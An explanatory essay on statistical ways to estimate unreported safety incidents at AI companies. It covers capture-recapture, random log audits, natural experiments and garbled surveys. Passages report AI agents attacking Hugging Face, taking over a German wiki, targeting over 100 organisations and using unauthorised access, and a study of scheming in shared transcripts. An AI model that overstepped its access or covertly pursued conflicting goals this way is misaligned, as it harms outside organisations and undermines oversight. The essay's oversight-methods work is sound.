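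An AI company could audit the logs of its coding agents in the same way, with triggers such as a permission error or a deleted file. The main difficulty would be that incidents are rarer than in the hospital sample, which contained 49 events per 100 admissions. If one agent session in 1,000 contains an incident, 795 randomly chosen logs would contain fewer than one on average. The company could instead read one in 10 of the sessions with a trigger and one in 1,000 of the rest, and count each incident it found as 10 or 1,000, respectively. The estimate would then depend heavily on chance, because a single incident found in a session without a trigger would add 1,000 to the total.

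### Two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of incidents from two lists, even if neither is complete. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*). To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the fish in the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

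Let *N* be the unknown number of incidents, *n*₁ the number that staff reported, *n*₂ the number that reviewers found in the logs, and *m* the number on both lists. If being in the logs makes an incident neither more nor less likely to have a report, staff should have reported the same share of the logged incidents as of all incidents:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose a company has 200 incidents. Staff report 60 of them (30%), and reviewers find 90 in the logs (45%). If the lists are independent, 30% of the 90 logged incidents, or 27, also have a report. The company doesn't know the true total, but it can estimate it as 60 × 90 / 27 = 200. It can also estimate the reporting probability as 27/90, or 30%.

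The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and the same set of possible incidents.
- Every entry is a real incident.
- The company can tell when two entries describe the same incident.
- Appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

An anonymous report may be impossible to match to a log entry because it leaves out the date and the system to protect its author. If the company overlooked 5 of the 27 matches, it would estimate 60 × 90 / 22 = 245 incidents rather than 200. A reporting form that asks for a session number would make matching easier, but it could also help a manager identify the author.

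The two lists can also influence each other. If the safety team asks the engineer to file a report after each log alert, the overlap might grow to 50, and the estimate would fall to 108. If engineers don't bother to report anything the monitoring has already flagged, the overlap might shrink to 18, and the estimate would rise to 300. The company can reduce this problem by recording whether the person who filed a report already knew about the alert.

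### When both sources miss the same incidents

Some incidents are easy for both people and monitoring software to notice. Suppose half of the 200 incidents are easy to notice and half are hard.

| | Incidents | Reported by staff | Found in logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 100 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Hard to see | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 90 | 41 |

The lists are as long as before, and within each row they are independent. But the overlap has risen from 27 to 41, so the estimate falls to 60 × 90 / 41 = 132. The two lists contain 109 different incidents, so the company would conclude that it had missed 23, when it had missed 91.

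If it could sort incidents into easy and hard ones, it could apply the formula to each group separately. That would give 50 × 80 / 40 = 100 easy incidents and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 hard ones, which is correct. However, the second figure depends on a single match. With two matches, the estimate for hard incidents would be 50, and with none, the formula would give no answer.

Incidents that neither source can record are a more serious problem. Suppose managers also dropped 50 safety tests, leaving no trace in the agents' logs. If staff reported 30% of these, as they do with other incidents, the staff list would grow by 15, and the estimate in the independent example would be 75 × 90 / 27 = 250. This is the correct total, even though the logs contain none of the dropped tests. But if staff were too afraid to report any of them, both lists and their overlap would be the same as if the tests had gone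 ahead. The estimate would be 200, and nothing in the data would indicate that 50 incidents were missing.

An analyst can check how much this kind of dependence would matter by using an odds ratio. This is the odds that staff report an incident that is in the logs, divided by the odds that they report one that isn't. It equals 1 if the lists are independent. The number of incidents on neither list is

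odds ratio × (staff list only × logs only) / both.

In the example with easy and hard incidents, 19 are only on the staff list, 49 only in the logs, and 41 on both.

| Assumed odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 132 |
| 3 | 68 | 177 |
| 4 | 91 | 200 |
| 5 | 114 | 223 |

The true odds ratio is 4, but the company can't work that out from its two lists, since every row of the table is compatible with them. The count of 109 incidents found is the only figure that doesn't depend on the assumption.

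### Workplace injuries in six states

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied the method to injuries that kept people off work in six US states between 1998 and 2001. One list came from workers' compensation claims, and the other from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers about injuries. The researchers matched cases by details such as the worker's name, the employer and the date of the injury.

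In Washington state, 104,664 injuries were in both the survey and the compensation records, 95,590 were only in the compensation records, and 5,648 were only in the survey. If the two sources were independent, about 5,200 more injuries (95,590 × 5,648 / 104,664) were in neither. Across the six states, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries and the compensation systems more than 180,000, including about 69,000 that both missed.

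They didn't believe the lists were independent. In some workplaces the same person fills in the survey and files the claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either list. They therefore treated their estimate of the total as a lower bound and repeated the calculation with higher odds ratios. In New Mexico, the estimated share of injuries on at least one list was 84% with an odds ratio of 1 and 57% with an odds ratio of 5.

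Worker surveys give some idea of which odds ratio is realistic. In Oregon, a population survey suggested that 61% of workplace injuries in 2002 led to a compensation claim. Boden and Ozonoff estimated 77% for the state if the lists were independent and 61% with an odds ratio of 5. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the survey also counted injuries that caused no lost work time, and workers claim for those less often.

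Dependence between the lists affected the estimates more than the technical problems did. In a later analysis of California, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses: Sensitivity Analysis*, Boden estimated that the federal survey captured between 42% and 49% of injuries, depending on how he defined the cases and classified the firms. Assuming an odds ratio of 3 between the lists lowered these figures by about nine percentage points, while raising the number of matched cases by a tenth changed them by less than two. He concluded that studies of administrative records need to be supplemented by asking workers directly, since neither list includes injuries that workers never told their employers about.

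The same reasoning makes the two-list estimate a likely lower bound for an AI company, as long as staff and logs tend to catch the same conspicuous failures. That no longer holds if staff report only what the monitoring misses. The analyst also has to distinguish incidents that a source missed from incidents it was never meant to cover. Nestoriak and Pierce describe this problem in *Comparing Injury Data from Administrative and Survey Sources*. The federal survey samples only some workplaces, so an injury may be absent because the employer wasn't in the sample. Similarly, an AI company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have to exclude older incidents before comparing the lists.

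### What a third list adds

An analyst with only two lists has to assume how strongly the lists depend on each other. A third list lets the analyst measure that dependence for some incidents. Suppose the company with 100 easy and 100 hard incidents also collects complaints from customers and other outsiders, and these complaints cover 40 of the easy incidents and 10 of the hard ones.

| Where the incident appears | Incidents |
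|---|---|
| Staff reports, logs and complaints | 16 |
| Staff reports and logs | 25 |
| Staff reports and complaints | 5 |
| Logs and complaints | 17 |
| Staff reports only | 14 |
| Logs only | 32 |
| Complaints only | 12 |
| Nowhere | 79 (unknown to the company) |

Among the 50 incidents with a complaint, the analyst can see all four combinations of staff reports and logs, including the 12 incidents that appear in neither. The odds ratio for these incidents is (16 × 12) / (5 × 17) = 2.26, which suggests that staff reports and logs are not independent. If the same odds ratio applies to incidents without a complaint, about 2.26 × (14 × 32) / 25 = 40 incidents are missing from all three lists. Adding the 121 known incidents gives a total of about 161.

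That estimate is better than 132 but still well below 200. The odds ratio among incidents without a complaint is actually 4.4, because most of the hard incidents are in that group. The company can't calculate this without the 79 incidents it doesn't know about. Comparing the lists two at a time would give false reassurance. Staff reports and logs give an estimate of 132 incidents, logs and complaints 136, and staff reports and complaints 143. These estimates are close together because they all miss the same incidents.

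*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common ways to deal with dependence between lists. One is to measure every trait that affects whether an incident appears on a list, and to assume that the lists are independent among incidents with the same traits. The other is to model the dependence and assume only that its most complicated form is absent, as in the calculation with three lists. That assumption allows more kinds of dependence but becomes hard to interpret with more than three lists. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes a less demanding approach, which requires only one pair of lists known to be independent among incidents with the same traits.

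Under any approach, the data can't confirm the assumption that links known incidents to unknown ones. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends giving no estimate if nobody can find a suitable assumption. This is good advice for dropped safety tests, about which a company may have almost no information. For incidents that do appear in logs, a table of totals under several odds ratios is still useful to a board, as long as nobody presents one row as the result.

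### Making the lists independent

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing at random which logs to review. Whether an employee reported an incident is then unrelated to whether its log is reviewed. Doerfler and colleagues call the random sample an "anchor stream" and show that it makes the two-list formula valid however unrepresentative the other list is. They applied it to cancer recurrences in Atlanta, combining a registry's reports from doctors and hospitals with a review of the records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

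Suppose the company with 200 incidents ran 10,000 agent sessions, and each incident happened in a different one. Staff reported 60 incidents. Reviewers then read a random 1,000 sessions and find 20 incidents, of which staff had reported 6. The two-list formula gives 60 × 20 / 6 = 200. Because the company knows that it sampled a tenth of the sessions, it can also use a more precise formula from Doerfler and colleagues:

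total = reported incidents + (unreported incidents in the sample / share sampled).

The estimated total is 60 + 14 / 0.1 = 200 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 270. Scaling up the audit's 20 incidents without using the staff reports would give the same estimate but a wider interval, from 118 to 282. Employee reports therefore improve the estimate even when they are badly biased, because the company only has to estimate the number of incidents that staff did not report.

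*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), which describes the design for disease testing, says to select people only after voluntary testing has closed, so that selection can't influence who volunteers. An AI company should likewise wait until the usual reporting period has ended before it announces which sessions it will review.

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers fail to recognise incidents. If they noticed only half of the incidents in the sample, they would find 10, including 3 that staff had reported, and the estimate would be 60 + 7 / 0.1 = 130. To check for this, the company could plant some known incidents in the sample and count how many the reviewers find.

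### A sudden rise in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event makes people search much harder for old misconduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors betting that share prices would fall all had strong reasons to look for old problems.

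The method starts from the fact that the share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share that commit it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Therefore

share committing fraud = share caught / chance of being caught.

To estimate the chance of being caught, the researchers looked at frauds that had begun before the scandal, so that the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, any difference in how many frauds came to light must be due to the scrutiny. Suppose these earlier frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients. The usual chance of detection would then be 1/3 if the extra scrutiny found every fraud, and lower if it missed some. If it found 80% of them, for example, the usual chance would be 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%.

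Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. By "fraud" they mean alleged fraud, because companies usually settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

The most obvious objection is that Andersen's clients may have committed fraud more often than other companies. If they did so 1.5 times as often, the estimated chance of detection would rise from 33% to 50%. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no more accounting corrections among Andersen's clients than among similar companies, which makes a large difference in fraud rates less likely but doesn't exclude a small one.

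Suspicion may have produced more accusations as well as more discoveries. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that another auditor would have accepted, which would make the usual detection rate look too low. Scrutiny of other companies probably also increased after Enron, which would make it look too high. The estimate also depends on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29% for fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the financial regulator took action. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that a quarter of fraud is detected and that one in seven companies commits it. The exact detection rate is therefore uncertain, but even the highest of these estimates implies that almost half of the misconduct stays hidden.

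### Departures, subpoenas and outside reviews at AI companies

To repeat this calculation, an analyst needs a case where some teams or companies came under extra scrutiny for reasons unrelated to how many incidents they had. Dismissals such as those at OpenAI don't meet this condition, because they may be connected to the incidents themselves and can frighten the remaining staff while attracting outside attention.

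Routine changes of manager are more promising, because a new manager has little reason to protect a predecessor's decisions. Suppose 40 teams get a new manager because of parental leave or a relocation, and 12 incidents from before the change come to light. In the same months, 16 equally old incidents come to light at 160 teams that kept their manager. That is 0.3 incidents per team compared with 0.1, so at most a third of old incidents normally come to light in that time. The comparison fails if managers tend to leave troubled teams, or if new managers are too busy to look into the past.

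Nolan reports that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, began investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI could compare its own incident records before and after its lawyers searched for documents. If it had 40 incidents on record for the first half of the year and the search uncovered 60 more from the same period, its records had covered at most 40% of that period's incidents. Comparing OpenAI with companies that received no subpoena would be misleading, because the state chose OpenAI partly in response to its incidents.

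That estimate would measure record keeping rather than employees' silence. Some of the 60 incidents might appear in chat messages where engineers told their managers exactly what happened. The company would need to check whether any employee had reported each incident in any form. A subpoena also produces only what someone wrote down, and employees who expect one may write less.

An outside review would help estimate unreported incidents if the reviewers chose what to examine at random. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days of access, and critics considered both the time and the access inadequate. A review of a single known incident can explain its causes, but it can't show how many others exist. If the reviewers had spent those six days on randomly chosen sessions, the company would have learned less about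 the Hugging Face attack but more about what share of its incidents staff report.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The first known report of the Hugging Face attack came from Hugging Face itself, which disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. An OpenAI engineer may have noticed something before then, or an automated alert may have gone off, but these dates don't show that anyone saw the attack and kept quiet.

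Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan writes that the company had reportedly known about it for months. OpenAI had therefore detected the incident, though it isn't established whether it did so through an employee or a log. The case is evidence that the company delayed disclosing an incident, and an analyst would probably be wrong to count it as an employee's failure to report.

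Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One was an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had targeted for the second time. OpenAI very likely searched its own logs to identify so many organisations, but something must have prompted the search. For these organisations, and for the case involving Medicare, it isn't established whether staff or the victims noticed the activity first, or whether it was first found in logs.

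| Case | Who made it public | Who first detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | The victim, as far as is known |
| German wiki | Independent researchers | Not established; OpenAI reportedly knew months earlier |
| Medicare | Not established | Not established |
| More than 100 notified organisations | OpenAI announced the total | Not established; a search of logs is likely |

These cases show that outsiders can discover incidents at an AI company, but they don't provide enough information to calculate how often its staff report them. For that, OpenAI would have to publish whether and when an employee reported each incident. It should also list every source that detected an incident, not only the first. If the company credits each incident to a single source, its lists can't overlap, and the two-list formula won't work.

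With that information, outsiders could estimate what share of the affected organisations OpenAI had notified. Suppose researchers had identified 10 affected organisations on their own before OpenAI sent its notices, and 8 of them were among the 100 it notified. The estimated number of affected organisations would be 100 × 10 / 8 = 125. With only 5 matches it would be 200, so a list of 10 is too short for a firm conclusion. The researchers would also have to show that they hadn't used OpenAI's announcements to decide where to look.

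### Public posts and company filings as second sources

People who use AI systems often post about strange behaviour. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They searched the transcripts for signs of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. After scoring the evidence and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents.

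Monthly reported incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The second figure is a rough check on whether people had become more interested in the subject. If the chance that someone posts an incident rises in proportion to interest in scheming, the underlying number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 / 1.7, or about 2.9. Part of that increase could be due to more people using AI agents. People who post screenshots may also differ greatly from people who debate scheming, so the correction could be too large or too small.

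Public monitoring doesn't rely on employees, journalists or a company's cooperation, and it can pick up technical failures that newspapers ignore. But it covers only products that the public can use, and only users who choose to post. It should be combined with employee reports in the two-list formula only if both lists are first limited to publicly available products, because staff also see incidents in unreleased models, which no user could post about. Suppose staff report 60 incidents, 40 of them in unreleased models, and public posts reveal 30, with 6 appearing in both lists. Using all 60 staff reports would give an estimate of 300 incidents. Limiting them to the 20 about public products would give an estimate of 100 incidents in those products, and the total for unreleased models would remain unknown.

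Companies' financial filings are a poor second source. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with the filings that listed companies must submit to the US financial regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Their filings usually warned about system failures in general terms, but almost never about harm to society, such as damage to the quality of public information. The filings would therefore produce few matches with employee reports, and the incidents they include would mostly be those that investors care about.

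### What logs cannot reveal

A log can show that an agent used a password without permission, but not that an engineer noticed and decided not to mention it. Even a perfect log review therefore measures only how many incidents went unreported, not why. Logs are also little help in finding incidents that consist of a human decision, such as a manager pressing an employee to drop a pathogen test or not to write a memo about monitoring.

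Other records can reveal some of these decisions indirectly. If a company lists the safety tests it plans before each release, it can compare the list with the results on file. If 40 tests were due and 34 have results, an auditor can ask about the other six. Each gap may have a good reason, such as an earlier test that made the missing one redundant. This check works only if someone made the list before the pressure began, because a manager who expects to run out of time can leave a test off the plan. The discouraged memo is harder to detect because no document was due. Only the researcher and her manager know about it, so an auditor would have to ask them.

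## Survey methods that protect the person answering

The researcher whose manager talked her out of writing a memo takes a risk if she tells an auditor, because her manager could guess it was her even if the auditor never wrote down her name. Survey researchers have developed ways for people like her to answer without giving anyone proof of what they said. Most of these methods estimate how many people have something to report but don't reveal what happened. A company that wants a case to investigate needs a different tool, such as an escrow, which holds a report until a second person files a matching one.

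### Why staff may not believe a promise of anonymity

A survey can identify people without asking for their names. If a company with 1,000 staff asks for each person's team, seniority and length of service, and there are 20 teams, 5 levels of seniority and 3 bands for length of service, the answers can form 300 combinations. That is an average of about three people per combination, and many combinations will fit only one person. Staff may also suspect that the company can trace a survey link or read traffic from a work laptop, and engineers at an AI company know better than most people how easy that is.

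In a small team, the details of an incident can identify the respondent even if the survey asks no personal questions. If four people knew about the planned pathogen test, including the manager who dropped it, an anonymous account of the decision must have come from one of the other three. Deleting the team's name wouldn't help, because the manager would recognise the test. The company's response can also reveal that someone spoke, as in the model of intimidation described earlier.

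In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) doubted that interviewers could do much to convince people it was safe to confide in them. He proposed asking for less information instead, so that even the interviewer wouldn't know what an answer meant.

### Randomised response

In Warner's method, each person uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. In a survey of AI staff, it might land on "I have seen an unreported incident" 75% of the time and on "I have not" 25% of the time. The employee says only whether the statement it landed on is true of her. A "yes" could therefore come from someone who saw an incident or from someone who didn't.

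The analyst can still work out the overall share. If *p* is the chance of landing on the first statement and *y* is the share of people who say "yes", then

true share = (*y* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

If 35% say "yes", the true share who have seen an unreported incident is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20%. Only 43% of the people who said "yes" had seen one.

The spinner adds random error, so the survey needs more people. In Warner's example, where the true share is 50%, a direct question needs about 100 truthful respondents for a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the spinner needs about 400. The spinner can still give a more accurate estimate if people lie when asked directly. Warner also considered a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to the sensitive group and one in ten of those members would deny it when asked directly. The direct estimate is then 6 points too low on average.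 With *p* at 0.7, the average squared error of the spinner method is 40% of the direct method's.

These comparisons assume that everyone follows the spinner, but nervous employees may not. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant in which people roll a die, say "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. If 20% have seen an unreported incident, about 47% should say "yes". But if half of the people who have nothing to report and roll a 1 or 2 refuse to give a false "yes", the share falls to 33%. The die alone would produce that share if nobody had seen an incident, so the estimate is zero.

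Under randomised response, people with nothing to report have a good reason to refuse an instruction to answer "yes", since a false "yes" might get them into trouble. If all of them refuse, every "yes" is real and no longer protects the person who gives it. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, therefore predict that randomised response does no better than a direct question when staff fear retaliation. In laboratory experiments for an earlier version of the paper (2019), players didn't follow the theory exactly at first, but their behaviour moved towards it when they could learn from what others had done. A company might therefore get useful answers at first and much worse ones as it repeats the survey.

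### The list experiment

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides staff into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week". The other sees the same four plus "I saw a safety incident that nobody reported". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20% of staff saw an unreported incident.

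The harmless statements add a lot of noise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, a survey of 100 staff has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as large as the share being measured. Matching the 4-point standard error of a direct question to 100 people would take about 2,500 respondents. Few AI companies have that many employees who could see incidents.

The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering five admits to all of them. Boudreau and colleagues point out that when the method is used repeatedly at work, a manager whom high numbers would incriminate can tell staff to give the lowest plausible number.

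### Garbling

With garbling, the survey software adds the random error, so staff are free to answer truthfully. The software always records a "yes" as "yes", but it switches a known share of "no" answers to "yes". A manager who obtained the records couldn't be sure that a particular person with a recorded "yes" had given that answer.

Suppose the software switches 20% of "no" answers, and 36% of the records say "yes". The recorded share is the true share plus a fifth of everyone else, so

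true share = (recorded share − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 20%.

Of every 100 records, 20 are real "yes" answers and 16 are "no" answers that were switched to "yes". So 20 of the 36 recorded "yes" answers, or 56%, are real.

Switching more answers protects respondents better but makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the standard error rises from 4 percentage points for a direct question to 6 when some answers are switched. The table assumes that the true share is 20% and that everyone tells the truth.

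| "No" answers switched | Records that say "yes" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real | Standard error with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 28% | 71% | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 36% | 56% | 6.0 points |
| 40% | 52% | 38% | 8.3 points |

The protection is greatest for rare experiences. If only 2% of staff have something to report and the software switches 20% of "no" answers to "yes", a recorded "yes" is real 9% of the time. If half of the staff have something to report, a recorded "yes" is real 83% of the time, and a manager could reasonably assume that anyone with one had something to report.

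In a team of 20, the standard error is 13 points, so an estimate of 20% is compatible with anything from zero to nearly half the team. A team in which nobody had seen anything would have four recorded "yes" answers on average, but seven or more about 9% of the time. Among ten such teams, the chance that at least one reaches seven is about 60%, so a company that investigated teams with high counts would often pick one where nobody had seen anything.

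Boudreau and colleagues reduce the noise by fixing in advance how many records the software sets to "yes". If it sets exactly 20 of 100 records to "yes", whatever those people answer, the standard error falls from 6 points to about 4.5. In a team of 20 with four preset records, five "yes" records mean that at least one person actually answered "yes". That certainty helps the analyst, but it also lets a manager who knows the preset number infer that somebody complained.

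### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They tried to reach 3,578 workers from 112 production teams and surveyed 2,245 of them by phone, outside working hours. Most of the others did not answer the phone. The interviewers, all women, worked for a research institute, not the manufacturer.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to garbling with a 20% switching rate. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and whether she asked which team and supervisor the worker had. She then asked whether the supervisor had done any of several things to the worker in the past year, without asking which. The researchers discarded 101 interviews by someone who hadn't followed the procedure and one with a worker under 18, leaving 2,143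 workers in the analysis.

| Harassment by a supervisor | Said "yes" to a direct question | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The direct figures come from the group that had to name their team and had no friendly chat. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are less precise than they look, because only six or seven people in that group reported either type. A rough 95% interval for the increase in physical harassment runs from 2 to 7 points, or about 130% to 440%, so even the low end is a large effect.

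The garbled responses also suggest that the manufacturer's own channels would have revealed only roughly one in six cases of physical harassment. Among workers who were asked directly, about 1% said they had suffered it and reported it internally, while the estimated share who had suffered it was 5.7% with garbling.

Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor didn't significantly increase reporting, and neither did the friendly chat. This suggests that deleting a few identifying questions may not reassure people much. These steps showed some sign of working better when combined with garbling, perhaps because people have to trust the interviewer before they believe that the software will switch answers.

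No one knows the true rate of harassment at these plants, so the higher figures might include mistakes. Almost 9% of workers in the garbling group got at least one question about the procedure wrong. When the researchers counted these workers' answers as "no", garbling still raised each type of report by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone directly about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to say "yes", which counts against the idea that the explanation of garbling simply made people more trusting.

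It is less clear whether workers responded to the actual odds or to the assurance that reporting was safe. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) registers a larger trial that compares high and low switching rates, with a target of 5,377 workers. If a very low rate works as well as a high one, the assurance probably matters more than the actual odds.

### Whether garbling would work on AI researchers

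AI researchers can understand garbling more easily than most people. The garment workers averaged under seven years of schooling, yet most answered the questions about the procedure correctly. AI researchers could read the code that switches the answers. They also have something to fear, as the dismissals at OpenAI illustrate, and garbling is meant to reduce the fear that someone will trace an answer back to them.

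Like anonymity, though, garbling doesn't help when employees think reporting is futile or fail to recognise an incident. The garment workers were describing what someone had done to them, whereas most AI staff who see an incident are witnesses, and Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses may gain less from speaking up. AI staff may also be less willing to trust software that their employer paid for, because they know how it could be rigged.

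This experiment doesn't justify multiplying the reporting rate from a direct survey of AI staff by three or four. The increase for threats, the least sensitive of the three types, was only 45%, and questions about AI incidents could be more or less sensitive than questions about threats. A company can measure the effect by asking half of its staff directly and garbling the other half's answers.

### How the methods perform against known answers

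Researchers can check a survey about voting against the official count. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) did this for an anti-abortion referendum in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against it. Indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response and the endorsement experiment were the least biased. An endorsement experiment infers people's views from whether an endorsement changes how they rate something else.

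This is good evidence that randomised response can work, and it doesn't contradict the pessimistic theory. The voters answered a survey about a past vote, and their employer had no obvious interest in the answers. Staff who answer every few months and could lose their jobs have more reason to ignore the spinner and more chances to learn how others behave.

Indirect methods sometimes produce too many admissions. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) found false positives with the crosswise model, a variant of randomised response that replaces the spinner with a second, harmless question. A survey might ask an employee whether she has seen an unreported incident and whether her mother was born between January and March. She says only whether her two answers are the same.

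Careless answers alone can inflate survey estimates. *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* explains that random answers pull estimates from the crosswise model towards 50%. If the true share is 2% and one person in ten answers at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, and a board would think incidents were more than three times as common as they are.

Researchers have often assumed that a method is better if it produces more admissions. Wolter and Diekmann question this in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, because the extra admissions may come from people who have nothing to admit. The Bangladesh experiment partly depends on the same assumption, so the checks for confusion are very important.

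Direct questions may also mislead less than their critics suggest. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, analysed three decades of list experiments and found that the bias from sensitive questions is often under 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. With 100 respondents and a true share of 20%, garbling is more accurate than a direct question only if underreporting lowers the direct estimate by more than about 5 points. For many questions, asking directly would be better.

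But a bias of only a few percentage points can mean that most cases of a rare problem go unreported. In Bangladesh, garbling raised reports of physical harassment by less than 5 points, which suggests that about three quarters of victims did not report it when asked directly. Serious AI incidents are probably rare enough for the same to apply. Political surveys also rarely ask people to incriminate their boss.

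### Reporting escrows

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, address the disadvantage of being the first to speak. In an information escrow, a victim of harassment gives a private complaint to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if another person complains about the same harasser, so nobody has to accuse a powerful person alone. Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* (2014) describes plans for Callisto, an online system based on this idea for students at US colleges.

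Whether an escrow reveals more incidents than open reporting depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose witnesses decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of reporting openly but a 40% chance of using an escrow that releases reports once it holds two.

| Witnesses | Chance of an open report | Chance that the escrow releases a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |

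An escrow could help with the dropped pathogen test if several people knew the test had been dropped. It would not help the researcher whose memo was discouraged, since her manager is the only other person who knows. It could even reduce reporting if people who would have spoken openly use the escrow instead and nobody else files a matching report.

Boudreau and colleagues think escrows would help little where victims are isolated, and their figures suggest that many are. In teams where at least one worker had been sexually harassed, they estimated only an 8% chance of a second victim. However, they based this estimate on about seven workers per team, and whole teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of a whole team had been sexually harassed, as the garbled answers suggest, that would be about four people. An escrow open to everyone might therefore find more matches than the survey did.

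Matching reports is harder for AI incidents than for harassment, where two complaints can name the same person. One engineer might describe an agent that used the wrong password, and another a setting that changed overnight, without either knowing it was the same event. The intermediary would need to ask for the model, the system and the week. A manager could also file a false report about his own decision, to find out whether anyone else had reported it. To prevent this, the intermediary should contact both people who filed reports privately before releasing anything.

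### Estimates and cases

A garbled survey may show that 20% of staff know of a dropped safety test, but not which test it was. If the company investigated all 36 people out of 100 whose answers were recorded as "yes", it would question 16 who had said "no" and press the other 20 to explain themselves. Staff would then have good reason not to trust the next survey.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest that employers respond to such uncertain evidence only with moderate measures, such as sending a manager on a training course. An AI company could audit a random sample of logs or test plans, which might uncover a case without anyone having to confirm their survey answers.

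Unlike a garbled survey, a hotline or an escrow can give investigators a date, a system and a witness to question, but it can't give them a reliable count. A company needs both methods and has to keep their records separate, because garbling no longer protects someone whose survey answers are stored with her written account.

### A survey for an AI company

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 technical staff, including contractors. It could pay a university or survey institute that does no other work for the company to survey them every three months. The contract would forbid that institution from handing over individual records. The survey would take five minutes of paid time and would not run in the week before a major release. People who had left in the past three months would also receive it.

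The respondent's browser should switch some answers before sending them, so that the institute never receives the originals. In the Bangladesh survey, by contrast, the interviewer heard each worker's real answer. The institute should publish the code so that staff can check it. The browser should also determine separately for each answer whether to switch it. Presetting the number of records to switch would be more precise, but somebody would then hold a list showing which ones were false.

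| Question about the past three months | Method |
|---|---|
| Did an AI agent use access that nobody had granted it? | Garbled |
| Did your team drop or shorten a planned safety test? | Garbled |
| Did anyone discourage you from putting a safety concern in writing? | Garbled |
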